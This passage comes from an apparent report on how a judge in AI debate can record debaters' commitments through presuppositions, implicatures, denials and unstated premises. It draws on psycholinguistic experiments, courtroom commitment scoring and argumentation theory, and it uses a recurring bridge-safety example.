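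Closure needs more care when the claims are hedged. Suppose the defender gives ten reasons that together entail that the bridge is safe, and says it is 90% sure of each. If the reasons are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The defender may have other grounds for thinking the bridge is safe, but it hasn't committed itself to being 90% sure of the conclusion, and an opponent who says it has is overstating its commitment.

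### Presupposition

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. The usual test is to negate the sentence and see whether it still takes the same thing for granted. "The bridge passed its inspection last year" entails that the bridge has passed an inspection, and it presupposes that there was an inspection last year. "The bridge did not pass its inspection last year" loses the entailment but still presupposes the inspection, as does the question "Did the bridge pass its inspection last year?"

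A defender who says "The bridge passed its inspection last year" cannot deny that an inspection took place without contradicting itself, so this presupposition binds the defender as firmly as an entailment. Unlike an entailment, it usually also commits an opponent who denies the sentence. An opponent who answers "No, it didn't pass its inspection last year" rejects the defender's claim but accepts that there was an inspection, which would conflict with a later argument that nobody had inspected the bridge for years. The opponent's commitment is weaker than the defender's, though, because the opponent could have added "because nobody inspected it" without contradicting itself. Speakers sometimes use a negative sentence to reject the presupposition as well, so the judge should read to the end of the turn before recording anything.

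Many words and constructions carry presuppositions. "The council repaired the cables" presupposes that the cables were damaged, "The cables are rusty again" that they were rusty before, and "It was the council that closed the bridge" that somebody closed it. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2016) argues that presuppositions hide the speaker's responsibility rather than the content. The content is in the sentence, but the speaker presents it as something everyone already accepts, as if it were in the participants' commitment stores. If the defender says "Since the council repaired the cables, lorries have crossed without trouble", an opponent who replies only about the lorries may seem to have accepted that the repair happened, and under Mackenzie's rule that silence implies consent, it might well have. Recording the repair as the defender's commitment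 and leaving the opponent free to dispute it later would be safer.

Questions can carry presuppositions too, and a system will miss them if asking a question never changes any commitment store. "Why did the council hide the crack?" presupposes that there was a crack and that the council hid it. An opponent who asks this puts both accusations to the judge without asserting either. It seems fair to enter both in the opponent's store and make the opponent defend them.

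### Conversational implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice coined the term "conversational implicature" for what speakers convey beyond what they say. On his account, listeners normally expect speakers to be truthful, informative enough, relevant and clear, and they use these expectations, which he called maxims, to work out what a speaker means. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge is safe and is told that it passed its inspection last year. A cooperative speaker who knew that the bridge had failed another inspection since then would have said so, because the later result matters more. The listener therefore concludes that the speaker knows of no such failure.

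What a listener can infer depends on what the speaker knows. The legal article *Express and Implied Terms* quotes an example from John Stuart Mill. If someone says "I saw some of your children today", the parent may infer that the speaker did not see them all, but only if the speaker must have known whether the children were all there. Similarly, the defender's sentence about last year's inspection suggests something about this year only if the judge thinks the defender would have heard of a more recent one.

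Grice's test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it. The defender could say "The bridge passed its inspection last year, but it failed another in March." This would hurt the defender's case, but it is not a contradiction. A change of context can also remove an implicature. If the opponent had asked in which years the bridge passed, "The bridge passed its inspection last year" would imply nothing about later failures.

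*Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes cancelling an implicature from denying it convincingly, using an example adapted from Grice. Mary fears that her husband is having an affair and asks her friend Susy what she thinks. Susy says that she saw him at the cinema with a woman the other day. The woman was his sister, whom Susy knows well. Susy could have cancelled the implicature by adding this at once. When Mary confronts her later, Susy says that she never meant to suggest an affair, but Mary is unlikely to believe her. The plausibility of a denial is a matter of degree, unlike cancellability. So if the defender mentions the failed inspection together with the pass, the judge should not attribute to it the claim that the bridge has had a clean record since. If the defender disowns that claim only after the opponent has produced the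 inspection report, the judge has good reason to be less willing to accept the denial.

### Are people held to what they imply?

The evidence on how firmly implied claims commit a speaker comes from experiments on human conversation. Some theorists, including Boulat in *The Pragmatics of Commitment* (2023) and Morency and colleagues, tie commitment to the strength of the hearer's assumptions. Mazzarella and colleagues instead measured what a speaker loses when a message turns out to be false, which is easier to observe.

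Participants read one of four stories about working life. In one, the reader is a supervisor who arrives at the office to give a presentation and finds the projector missing. One colleague, Adam, says that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Another, Joe, says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. Both answers convey that Louis took the projector. The supervisor later learns that the projector was misplaced and that Louis used a different one. Participants then chose which colleague to punish with a demeaning project and which to trust for advice on finding a kindergarten. Other participants compared a confident speaker with an unsure one, or read a version in which a colleague presupposed the false information, as in "It was Louis who removed the projector."

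| Speakers compared | Participants | Trusted more often | Punished more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and unsure | 37 | Unsure (84%) | Confident (73%) |
| Saying and presupposing | 43 | Presupposing (58%, not significant) | Saying (51%, not significant) |
| Saying and implicating | 41 | Implicating (73%) | Saying (63%, not significant) |
| Presupposing and implicating | 39 | Implicating (77%) | Implicating (51%, not significant) |

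People trusted a speaker who had implied a false message more than one who had said or presupposed it, but they were about equally likely to punish each. When the comparison between saying and implying was repeated, 35 of 50 participants trusted the speaker who had implied the message, and they split evenly on which speaker to punish. Two further experiments, with 225 participants and a wider range of presuppositions, again found no overall difference between presupposing and saying. This supports recording a debater's presuppositions as firmly as its statements, even though it never asserted them.

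The results for implicature need more caution. Mazzarella and colleagues recruited 291 people for the first experiment but left out 130 who had not recognised the implicature, which was reasonable because they wanted to compare speakers whose meaning the participants had understood. With those people included, the preference for trusting the implicating speaker was even stronger, at about 83%. But the number of exclusions suggests that a judge could miss the same kind of hint in a debate. Also, in the projector story, Louis did give a presentation, so Joe's sentence was true and Adam's was false. People may have trusted Joe because he had said nothing false, rather than because they thought him less committed to what he implied.

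Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) studied promises in *Commitment and communication* and reached a different conclusion. In one of their stories, Jack has lent Ben €200 and needs it back to pay his rent by Monday. Ben replies, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back", and pays on Thursday. Some participants read a version in which Ben explicitly promised to pay before Monday. Others read a version with the same explicit promise, but the rent was not due until Friday, so the delay did no harm. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how far they agreed that Ben owed an apology, that they would rely on him in future, and that he had failed to live up to his promise.

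In this first study of 255 participants, the explicit and inexplicit versions did not differ significantly on any of these questions. Whether the other person was relying on the promise made a clear difference. People judged Ben more leniently when the rent was due on Friday, even though he had broken the same explicit promise.

Ben did say he would pay, and left out only the date. The second study, with 294 participants, tested promises that the speaker made only by implication. A host says that everyone coming to his party must bring something to eat, and James answers, "Sure, I'll be there!" but arrives with no food. People were no more willing to rely on James in future than on someone who had said "I'll bring some food", but they were less inclined to say he had broken a promise. A third study, with 310 participants, used a video clip and a comic strip and gave more mixed results. In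 the comic strip, people thought an apology more necessary after an explicit promise. In the video, they judged the speaker much the same whether or not anyone relied on the promise, perhaps because they thought someone still needed to watch the laptop in the video.

Across all six stories, Bonalumi and colleagues found no significant difference between explicit and implicit promises in people's willingness to rely on the speaker again. This counts against the idea that speakers can escape responsibility just by leaving things unsaid, though it does not prove that no difference exists. It also does not directly contradict the projector experiment, because a promise differs from a report, and someone forced to choose between two speakers may act on a difference too small to appear when separate groups rate one speaker each.

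Courts sometimes hold speakers only to what they literally say. In a case that Bonalumi and colleagues discuss, a lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had had one in Zürich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account there. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that it was not perjury. Bonalumi and colleagues regard this as an exception created by a formal institution. AI debate is also a formal institution, so its designers have to choose whether to follow the court and hold debaters only to the literal truth of what they say, or to follow the participants who judged James unreliable. The findings on promises suggest that the judge could usefully ask how much the verdict depends on the implied claim. If the case for the bridge depends on it not having failed an inspection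 since last year, the judge has more reason to hold the defender to that than to a passing hint about who paid for the inspection.

### Denials

Speakers accused of implying something false often say that they meant something else, and they can do this even with claims they have stated. Peet (2015), in *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability*, points out that when the meaning of a sentence depends on context, a speaker can blame the listener for misinterpreting it. For example, if a defender says "The bridge is safe" and the opponent mentions lorries, the defender can reply that it was only talking about pedestrians. The philosopher Sam Berstler, interviewed by MIT News in 2026, argues that a denial can work even when everyone can see that it is false.

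*Communication and deniability* (Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on how listeners respond to denials. In one story, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he says that he went to the laundry room. She later learns that he spent the afternoon with Sara, a new student. In one version Tommy and Thelma are a couple, so he has a reason to mislead her, and in another they are brother and sister. Half the participants also read that Tommy denied having said he was doing his own laundry and explained that he had been showing Sara how to use the washing machine. The 507 participants then rated from 1 to 6 how much they would blame the speaker for misleading the listener.

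People blamed the speaker more when he had a reason to mislead, but denials had no significant effect on blame. Among participants who did not read a denial, the odds of a higher blame rating were 1.86 times as great when he had such a reason. For those who did read one, the published estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.1, though the difference between the two ratios was not statistically significant. So the experiment gives reasonable evidence that a motive to mislead increases blame, but weaker evidence that it does so after a denial.

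The second experiment asked 752 people what they thought the speaker had meant. When they learned that their original interpretation was false, they were more willing to change it than Bonalumi and colleagues had expected, whether or not the speaker had a motive to deceive. The same habit would be worrying in a debate judge. Suppose the judge first takes the defender to mean that the bridge has had a clean record since last year. The opponent then produces the report of a failed inspection, and the judge decides that the defender can't have meant that. The opponent gains nothing by refuting the claim, because the judge no longer attributes it to the defender. To guard against this, the judge could write down what it takes the defender to mean before seeing the opponent's evidence.

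### Speakers who want to win

Grice's explanation of implicature assumes that the speaker is cooperating with the listener. Pinker (2007) argues in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* that theories of indirect speech need to allow for speakers whose goals conflict with their listeners'. In a debate, the defender wants the judge to believe that the bridge is safe whether or not it is. If the defender knows about a failed inspection in March, it has good reason not to mention it. The judge therefore cannot assume that the defender would have mentioned a failed inspection.

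This weakens the inference about the bridge more than the inference about the defender's commitments. By citing last year's pass as a reason to cross today, the defender invites the judge to assume that nothing has gone wrong since, even if the defender doesn't intend to be helpful. The judge can hold the defender to that assumption without believing it. But the judge is now inferring what the defender wants it to believe, and a debater can deliberately make that hard to determine.

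In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) give an example in the style of a cross-examination. A lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she ever falsified an incident report, and she replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once corrected one. A listener who assumes that she is cooperating will take this as a truthful denial. A more suspicious listener will notice that she has only suggested a denial, and that she can withdraw the suggestion if evidence turns up. Zheng and colleagues argue that speakers in such settings often follow Grice's maxims, or appear to, because seeming cooperative makes them more credible. They therefore stop using the maxims to infer what the speaker believes, and instead use breaches of them to judge how credible an answer seems.

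### Scoring commitments in the courtroom

Strategic Dialogue Assessment is a method for scoring each answer a witness gives by its effect on the witness's side. An annotator first decides what the answer commits the witness to, including anything it implies, and then classifies the commitment as beneficial if it helps the witness's side, detrimental if it helps the questioner, or neutral if it helps neither. A fourth class, "none", is for replies that neither give nor clearly imply an answer.

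The annotator also judges whether the answer was irrelevant, unclear or apparently untruthful, and whether it contradicted earlier testimony. These judgements determine a benefit and a penalty. In the table below, *V* starts at 0 and rises by 0.4 if the answer is irrelevant, 0.4 if it is unclear and 0.2 if it seems untruthful.

| Class of commitment | Benefit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 1 | *V* |
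| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 × *V* |
| Detrimental | *V* | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 |

If the witness contradicts himself, the penalty rises by a fifth of the benefit he has gained so far. He thus gains the most from a helpful commitment by answering clearly and relevantly, and he can reduce the harm from a damaging one by being vague.

Zheng and colleagues analyse part of the testimony of Richard Ofshe, an expert whom the defence called in one of the West Memphis Three murder trials to argue that police had coerced a confession. The prosecutor asks whether anything in the defendant's statement indicates that the officers gave him a particular detail of the crime. Ofshe replies, "In their statements? Perhaps there is no such record." This concedes the prosecutor's point, so the commitment is detrimental and the penalty is 1. But the annotation treats the answer as unclear because of "perhaps", so *V*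 is 0.4 and Ofshe also receives a benefit of 0.4. A plain "No" would have earned the same penalty and no benefit. Here is the same calculation for four of his answers.

| Ofshe's answer | Class | Benefit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police questions specified what the answers should be | Beneficial | 1 | 0 |
| Perhaps there is no such record | Detrimental | 0.4 | 1 |
| He corrects the prosecutor on the length of an interview | Neutral | 0.5 | 0.2 |
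| He says he must first break the interrogation into parts | None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The method tracks a witness over a whole examination by rescaling the running totals of benefit and penalty to make them comparable, then subtracting one from the other.

Zheng and colleagues admit that the particular numbers are somewhat arbitrary. The classes are also coarse, since a confession and a minor embarrassment both count as detrimental. A more basic limitation for a debate judge is that the scores record whether a commitment helped the speaker but not what the commitment was, so they could supplement a commitment store but not replace one. It would also be strange to copy the reward for vagueness into a debate. That reward may well describe how a jury reacts to "perhaps", but a judge looking for the truth would do better to ask whether there is a record.

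#### The testimony and its annotators

Zheng and colleagues collected cross-examinations from the West Memphis Three trials of 1994, the O. J. Simpson trial of 1995 and the Enron trial of 2006. The collection has 3,325 question-answer pairs, including 2,025 from the Simpson trial and only 74 from Enron. A journalist and two linguistics students annotated around 800 turns. All three annotated one complete cross-examination of about 150 turns, which let the researchers measure agreement between the annotators.

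The annotators agreed moderately well on the class of commitment, which records whether an answer had helped the witness. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much less on who had won each exchange (0.29). On average, they detected only 25% of the contradictions that another annotator had labelled, although there were few to find. This matters for debate because contradictions are among the main things a judge is supposed to catch.

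The benefit and penalty scores predicted an annotator's own verdict on each exchange about 75% of the time. The predictions were more accurate when the annotator gave logical argument as the reason for the verdict and less accurate when the reason was emotional. This suggests the scores capture part of what makes an answer effective. It doesn't show that the annotators understood the witness correctly, because the same people supplied both the scores and the verdicts.

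#### Models as annotators

The researchers gave the same task to twelve models or model settings, in pairs. In each pair, one answered directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The dates below are the models' release dates.

| Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | o3-mini (January 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview, reasoning off (May 2025) | The same model, reasoning on |
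| Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B (January 2025) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B (January 2025) |
| Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) | QwQ 32B (March 2025) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B (January 2025) |

The models usually agreed with people about whether an answer was relevant, clear and truthful, partly because most answers were. They were poor at judging how a commitment affected the witness. Their average agreement with the human annotators on the four classes was 0.14, compared with 0.59 among the annotators.

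Larger models did better than smaller ones. Their agreement on the classes was 0.10 higher on average, and the correlation between their benefit scores and the human scores was 0.16 higher. Writing out reasoning lowered the correlation for penalties by 0.10, while the average changes for benefits and for the classes were small and could have been due to chance. o3-mini was an exception to the general decline. Zheng and colleagues call these results exploratory, and all the models are well over a year old, so newer ones may do much better.

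Some of the written reasoning contained mistakes that would matter in a debate. The prosecutor asked Ofshe how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert, and he said that in one case a court had rejected a line of testimony based on his. A model first called this detrimental, then pointed out that he had limited the damage by explaining the circumstances, changed its answer several times and settled on beneficial. A judge that made this mistake in a debate would credit a debater for a concession. In another exchange, the prosecutor asked a witness to confirm that a woman's husband had pleaded guilty to certain charges, and the witness said no, he had pleaded guilty to different ones. The model took the "no" as correcting a suggestion that the husband had not pleaded guilty at all, when the question presupposed that he had. Zheng and colleagues note that written reasoning may not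 reflect how a model reached its answer, but the final labels were wrong in any case.

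## Supplying the premises a debater left unstated

A judge can find a presupposition by reading closely, because it depends on particular words, such as "again" or "its inspection", but an unstated premise may not depend on any particular word. To complete the argument "The bridge is safe to cross because it passed its inspection last year", the judge has to work backwards from the conclusion to find a premise that connects the stated reason to it. Several premises would do this, and the defender may accept some and reject others.

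An enthymeme is an argument that leaves out a premise or its conclusion. Theorists have disagreed for decades about how to complete one. In a report quoted in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*, Douglas Walton wrote that everyone at a 1996 summer institute admitted that finding missing premises was "a major, unsolved problem".

### Closing the gap

Write *P* for the stated premises and *c* for the conclusion. In the bridge argument, as the contradiction test showed, *P* does not entail *c*. The task is to find a set of further premises, *D*, such that

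*P* ∪ *D* ⊢ *c*

where ∪ joins the two sets and ⊢ means "entails".

This condition is too easy to meet. *D* could be the conclusion itself, or "All bridges are safe to cross", which would make the inspection irrelevant. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, therefore adds a requirement he calls preservation, which says that the new premises must not make the stated ones unnecessary. This still leaves infinitely many candidates, which Burke produces by taking any statement that entails the conclusion and joining it with "or" to a denial of the stated premises. For example, "Either the bridge did not pass its inspection last year, or all bridges are safe to cross" completes the argument and still needs the inspection result to do so, but nobody arguing about a bridge would have it in mind.

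The conditional "if *P*, then *c*" is always available as a candidate. It adds almost nothing, since the defender already conveyed as much by saying "because". It is also the weakest candidate. If *P* and the added premises *D* together entail *c*, then *D* alone entails "if *P*, then *c*", so every set of premises that completes the argument entails this conditional.

No rival premise that closes the gap can be more probable than the bare conditional, because each one entails the conditional, and a claim is never more probable than something it entails. Evidence that refutes the conditional therefore refutes all of these rivals, while evidence against a rival may not refute the conditional. A judge who attributes a stronger premise to the defender makes the argument easier to attack, and the defender may never have put that premise forward.

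### Three premises for the bridge

Here are three premises that a judge might supply for the defender.

| Added premise | Does it close the gap? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare conditional: "If the bridge passed its inspection last year, it is safe to cross" | Yes | Proof that this bridge passed and is nevertheless unsafe |
| General rule: "Every bridge that passed an inspection within the past year is safe to cross" | Yes, if the inspection took place within the past twelve months | One unsafe bridge, anywhere, that passed within the past year |
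| Reliability premise: "Such inspections rarely miss defects, and nothing has changed since" | Not strictly, but it makes the conclusion likely | Records of defects that inspectors missed, or evidence of damage since the inspection |

If the judge supplies the bare conditional, the opponent can refute it only by showing that the bridge is unsafe, which the opponent already had to show. The judge gains no smaller claim to check. The opponent can still ask the defender to justify the conditional, and the defender will then have to produce something more specific.

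The general rule is much easier to attack. Suppose the opponent reports that a bridge in another country collapsed two months after passing inspection. This refutes the rule but shows almost nothing about the bridge in question. If the defender was relying on the rule, the opponent has found a flaw in its argument. If not, the debaters have used their turns on a side issue, and the judge may mark the defender down for a claim it never made.

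With the reliability premise, the debaters argue about how often inspectors miss dangerous defects and what has happened to this bridge since the inspection, which a sensible person would want to know before crossing. The formal definition still excludes this premise, because "rarely" allows this bridge to be an exception. Burke notes that some writers require only that an added premise strengthen the inference. That seems the better requirement for most debates in English, where few arguments are meant as proofs. The judge also needs to read the wording with some tolerance, since a new coat of paint would make "nothing has changed" literally false.

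The choice also affects which contradictions the judge can find. Suppose the defender later argues that the old bridge upstream is dangerous, although it passed in the same month. This contradicts the general rule but not the bare conditional, which concerns only one bridge.

### The premise it needs and the premise it used

Someone who supplies a missing premise may be looking for an assumption the arguer used or one the argument needs, a distinction Burke takes from Robert Ennis, another writer on informal logic. To find a used assumption, one the arguer actually relied on, Ennis would look for whatever best explains why that person said what they said in that context. A needed assumption is one that somebody must add to make the argument as strong as possible, whatever the arguer had in mind.

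The premise a debater relied on can differ from the one that would best support its conclusion. A debater who argues that a bridge is safe because it was inspected may have relied on the crude belief that inspected bridges are always safe, even though the milder premise that inspections are usually reliable would make a better argument. A judge who only wants to know whether the bridge is safe should consider the better argument, but when the question is what the debater was claiming, the judge should not credit it with an argument it did not make.

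Burke mentions another aim in a footnote. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the founders of the pragma-dialectics school of argumentation theory, wanted to find the premise that a listener can hold the speaker to, even if the speaker thinks they left out a different one. Burke sees little use for this outside rhetoric and academic exercises, because he thinks people ultimately want either the intended argument or the strongest one. Debate before a judge looks like an exception, because what matters there is which premise the judge can hold the debater to.

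Burke advises anyone who wants to assess the strongest argument to add a missing premise only if they accept it themselves, and otherwise to criticise the inference without adding one. The opponent would then say that a pass last year does not show that the bridge is safe today, because a ship struck it in March. This avoids attributing the wrong hidden premise to the defender, because it attributes none. But it also adds nothing to the defender's commitment store, so the defender can rely on a different link between inspections and safety in its next turn.

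### Logical minimum and pragmatic optimum

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the bare conditional the "logical minimum". They treat it as a first step towards the "pragmatic optimum", a premise that makes the argument valid without breaking any rule of good communication. The analyst usually reaches this premise by generalising the conditional. Gerlofs repeats their example in *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010): "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman." The logical minimum is "If Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy", and the pragmatic optimum is "Real women are nosy". The general version makes explicit the prejudice that the conditional about Angie partly hides.

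Oswald (2016), in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, sets out their procedure in five steps. The analyst

1. identifies the argument that lacks a premise;
2. considers how much the context reveals;
3. lists the premises that would make the argument valid;
4. keeps those that belong to the speaker's commitments in that context;
5. picks the most informative of these.

Step 4 is the problem for a debate judge, because it assumes what the judge is trying to find out. Oswald similarly objects that van Eemeren and Grootendorst do not explain how to recognise a speaker's commitments and that they leave "informative" vague.

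Oswald's example is a Swiss tabloid article that mocked the actor Ashton Kutcher for giving marriage advice in a magazine just as his wife filed for divorce. Oswald lists eleven premises that could link the divorce to the conclusion that Kutcher is a poor marriage counsellor. Adding "If someone's marriage is unsuccessful, he is a poor counsellor" makes the argument valid. Adding "If someone's marriage is successful, he is a credible counsellor" instead makes it a textbook fallacy, because that premise leaves open whether divorced people can also give good advice. The journalist wrote neither sentence, so whether the argument is judged fallacious depends on which one the analyst adds.

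Oswald uses relevance theory, an account of how people understand one another, to make the choice of premise less arbitrary. According to the theory, listeners settle on the interpretation that gives them the most useful information for the least mental effort. Oswald would have the analyst compare the candidate premises by the same standard and attribute the best one to the speaker. He argues that an analyst has the same ability to understand language as any listener, and more time to use it. This is plausible for an analyst reading a newspaper, but a debate judge knows less than the speakers, and the premise that comes to mind most easily may be one that a debater deliberately led the judge to think of.

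Logicians also disagree about whether to generalise the conditional. In *Enthymematic Arguments*, Hitchcock defends a version in which the arguer assumes a universal generalisation over expressions that occur more than once in the argument. "The bridge" occurs in both the premise and the conclusion, so his rule gives something close to the general rule about bridges. Thomas Schwartz, another logician, also favours general premises, because he thinks they are more likely to be the arguer's underlying reason. Burke replies that a counterexample to the general premise may not refute the narrower one. A critic who then refuses to let the arguer fall back on the narrower premise is no longer assessing the strongest version of the argument.

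Gerlofs proposes keeping the conditional and the generalisation as separate parts of the argument. In one example, Tony says that Max can fly, because bats can fly. Bob answers that Max's wings are torn. If Tony's missing premise is "Bats can fly", Bob seems to have refuted it, and Tony has to withdraw a good generalisation. Gerlofs instead takes the premise to be "If Max is a bat, he can fly", with "Bats can fly" as Tony's reason for believing it. Bob has then refuted the conditional about Max but not the generalisation about bats.

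On this model, a commitment store could hold two entries for the bridge argument. Evidence that a ship struck the bridge in March would count against the conditional about this bridge, while evidence that inspectors often miss cracks would count against the ground. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst object that the logical minimum is superfluous because the speaker has already conveyed it by giving the argument. Gerlofs answers that the analyst only writes down what the speaker reasonably left out, and that van Eemeren and Grootendorst themselves accept the logical minimum as the missing premise in some contexts.

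More seriously, Gerlofs admits that adding a conditional can make bad reasoning look valid. For example, a father hears that a caller will ring again next year and concludes that the matter must be important, because "important matters take their time". This is a fallacy, since trivial matters can take their time too. But a careless analyst could add "If important matters take their time, then this is important", and the fallacy would disappear. A judge who adds a conditional should therefore ask whether it is true, and not count a valid reconstruction in the debater's favour.

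### Argumentation schemes

Some everyday arguments follow familiar patterns that argumentation theorists call schemes, such as appeals to experts or witnesses. Walton and Reed (2005) used schemes to fill in missing premises. The analyst identifies the scheme an argument follows and then looks up the premises it requires. If the defender says "The inspectors say that the bridge is safe", the argument follows the scheme for expert opinion, and the missing premise is that the inspectors are experts on bridge safety.

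Each scheme comes with critical questions. Gerlofs lists six for expert opinion, from a later collection by Walton, Reed and Macagno. The questions are how credible the expert is, whether the expert works in the right field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports the opinion. The opponent could ask the defender most of these unchanged.

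A scheme can also show that an argument is less incomplete than it looks. Prakken, in *Incomplete Arguments in Legal Discourse*, studied a Dutch civil dispute and found that many of its arguments plausibly did leave out a premise, often a statutory rule or a commonsense generalisation. Others looked incomplete but followed schemes that give a reason to believe something unless an exception turns up, such as temporal persistence, the assumption that things stay as they were. On this view, the defender may assume, without claiming, that nothing has happened to the bridge since last year, unless the opponent gives a reason to think otherwise. The judge would still let evidence of a collision defeat the argument, but would not enter "No ship has struck the bridge" in the defender's store as a claim.

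However, an argument may fit more than one scheme. The inspection argument could be an appeal to the inspectors' expertise or an inference from the bridge's condition last year to its condition now, and the missing premise differs between the two. The collection that Gerlofs cites has 60 schemes and about a hundred varieties. The lists of questions are also uneven; the one for witness testimony covers bias and consistency but omits whether the witness was in a position to see what happened. These are reasons to use the schemes mainly as a source of questions. If the judge picks the wrong scheme, asking a question from it wastes a little time, but attributing a premise from it could make the defender lose the debate.

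### Charity and parsimony

When several premises remain possible, many writers recommend charity, which means choosing the one that makes the arguer's case strongest. This guards against refuting a foolish argument that nobody made. Ennis, for instance, wanted the analyst to pick the most plausible premise. Burke's point about the bare conditional is a problem for this rule too. The bare conditional is at least as plausible as any other premise that closes the gap, so a judge who followed Ennis would have no reason to write down anything more informative.

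Charity to one debater also puts the other at a disadvantage. If the defender did rely on the crude general rule and the judge replaces it with the reliability premise, the opponent's example of a collapsed bridge loses most of its force, and the defender gets credit for the judge's repair. Oswald, citing work by Marcin Lewiński, suggests that the right amount of charity depends on the context. In debate, it seems fair to use charity only to choose between premises that fit the debater's words equally well, and to extend it to both sides.

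Fabio Paglieri rejects the usual appeal to charity in *No More Charity, Please! Enthymematic Parsimony and the Pitfall of Benevolence*. Paglieri and Woods (2011), in *Enthymematic parsimony*, argue that people leave premises out to save resources, given what they are trying to achieve. Spelling everything out would take time and bore the listener, who can usually supply the rest. On this account an enthymeme, an argument with unstated premises, is normal and efficient, and the listener isn't doing the speaker a favour by understanding it. Paglieri and Woods accept some versions of charity but think parsimony explains why they work.

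Parsimony suggests that the judge look for a premise the defender could expect its audience to supply with little effort. "Nothing serious has happened to the bridge since" passes this test, while a law about every bridge in the world does not. The test works less well when the speaker has something to hide. A debater limited to 150 words, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, will leave out what is obvious, but it may also leave out the weakest part of its argument. Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, examine how speakers can use unexpressed premises strategically. Hiding a weak premise may also be parsimonious, since it saves the debater the trouble of defending it, but the judge then can't tell from the omission whether the premise was too obvious to mention or too doubtful.

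### Dark-side commitments

Under all these rules, the judge works out the missing premise from the argument as it stands. Walton and Krabbe (1995), in *Commitment in Dialogue*, allow for commitments that emerge only as the dialogue goes on. They divide a participant's commitments into a light side, which everyone can see, and a dark side, which may be hidden even from the participant. Questions and challenges can reveal dark-side commitments. Walton, who also discusses the subject in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993), calls this the maieutic function of dialogue, from the Greek word for midwifery.

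The opponent might ask the defender whether last year's pass would still show that the bridge is safe if a ship had struck it in March. If the defender says no, its argument assumed that nothing like that had happened, and the judge can record that assumption. The opponent might then ask whether every bridge that passed last year is safe. If the defender says no again, the judge knows not to attribute that general rule to it. These two answers do more to narrow down the possible premises than any of the rules for choosing among them.

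Walton and Krabbe argue that how freely a debater may retract a commitment should depend on the kind of commitment and dialogue. They therefore combine dialogues with different rules, so that people can explore an issue freely in one part and must stand by their answers in another. An AI debate could do the same by letting debaters revise their opening arguments but not their answers under questioning.

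An opponent could claim to see almost anything on the dark side. As with consequences that nobody has worked out, the judge can wait until the debater accepts the alleged commitment or says something that entails it. It is harder to know whether a model has a dark side at all. The idea fits a person who has believed something for years without putting it into words. A model may answer one way when asked about the ship and another way when asked again. In that case, asking created a commitment and revealed nothing about the earlier argument. The judge can still hold the debater to its answer from then on, but the answer is weaker evidence of what the debater was relying on before anyone asked.

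### How often speakers leave premises out

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) measured how common unstated premises are in human speech by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, said about the risks of AI. Language models summarised each guest's views. Two models then independently listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, marked each premise as stated or implicit, and classified it by type. A third model compared the two lists and produced a final list. The figures here come from the September 2026 version of the paper.

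Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76.0% rested on at least one implicit premise. Premises about what is good or bad were the most likely to be implicit (42.5%), followed by definitions (39.7%) and claims about cause and effect (32.3%). Only about 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts were implicit.

One of the guests, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argued that guaranteeing the safety of a superintelligent AI forever would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the implicit premise that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and he would very probably agree. The investor Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models added the premise that "AI will destroy humanity" is an extraordinary claim. That unstated premise is exactly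 what his opponents would dispute.

The bridge argument has the same kind of gap. Even if the debaters agree on the chance of a collapse, they may disagree about whether it is low enough to call the bridge safe. None of the three candidate premises includes a standard for how low is low enough. The study suggests that speakers often leave such standards out, perhaps because they think everyone shares them.

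The 76.0% figure depends on which gaps the models filled, because almost no everyday argument is strictly valid, and so almost every one has a gap by the formal definition. The models also worked from summaries, so they may have counted a premise as implicit when a guest had stated it but the summary left it out. Koçak and colleagues assumed that each speaker's reasoning was meant to be coherent, and had the models supply premises accordingly. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that a careful reader would find the added premises sensible, but nobody asked the guests whether they accepted them.

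Podcast guests also talk for two or three hours to an interviewer who wants to understand them, while an AI debater has a few hundred words and an opponent looking for mistakes. The debater might leave more premises unstated to stay within the word limit, or state more of them to guard against attack.

### Filling gaps automatically

Two 2026 papers by the computer scientists Xuyao Feng and Anthony Hunter describe ways to add missing premises and check automatically whether they fill the gap in the reasoning. Both papers use short written arguments and stories, and neither concerns AI debate.

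#### The March 2026 method

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, March 2026) presents a four-step method that combines a language model with a logical reasoner.

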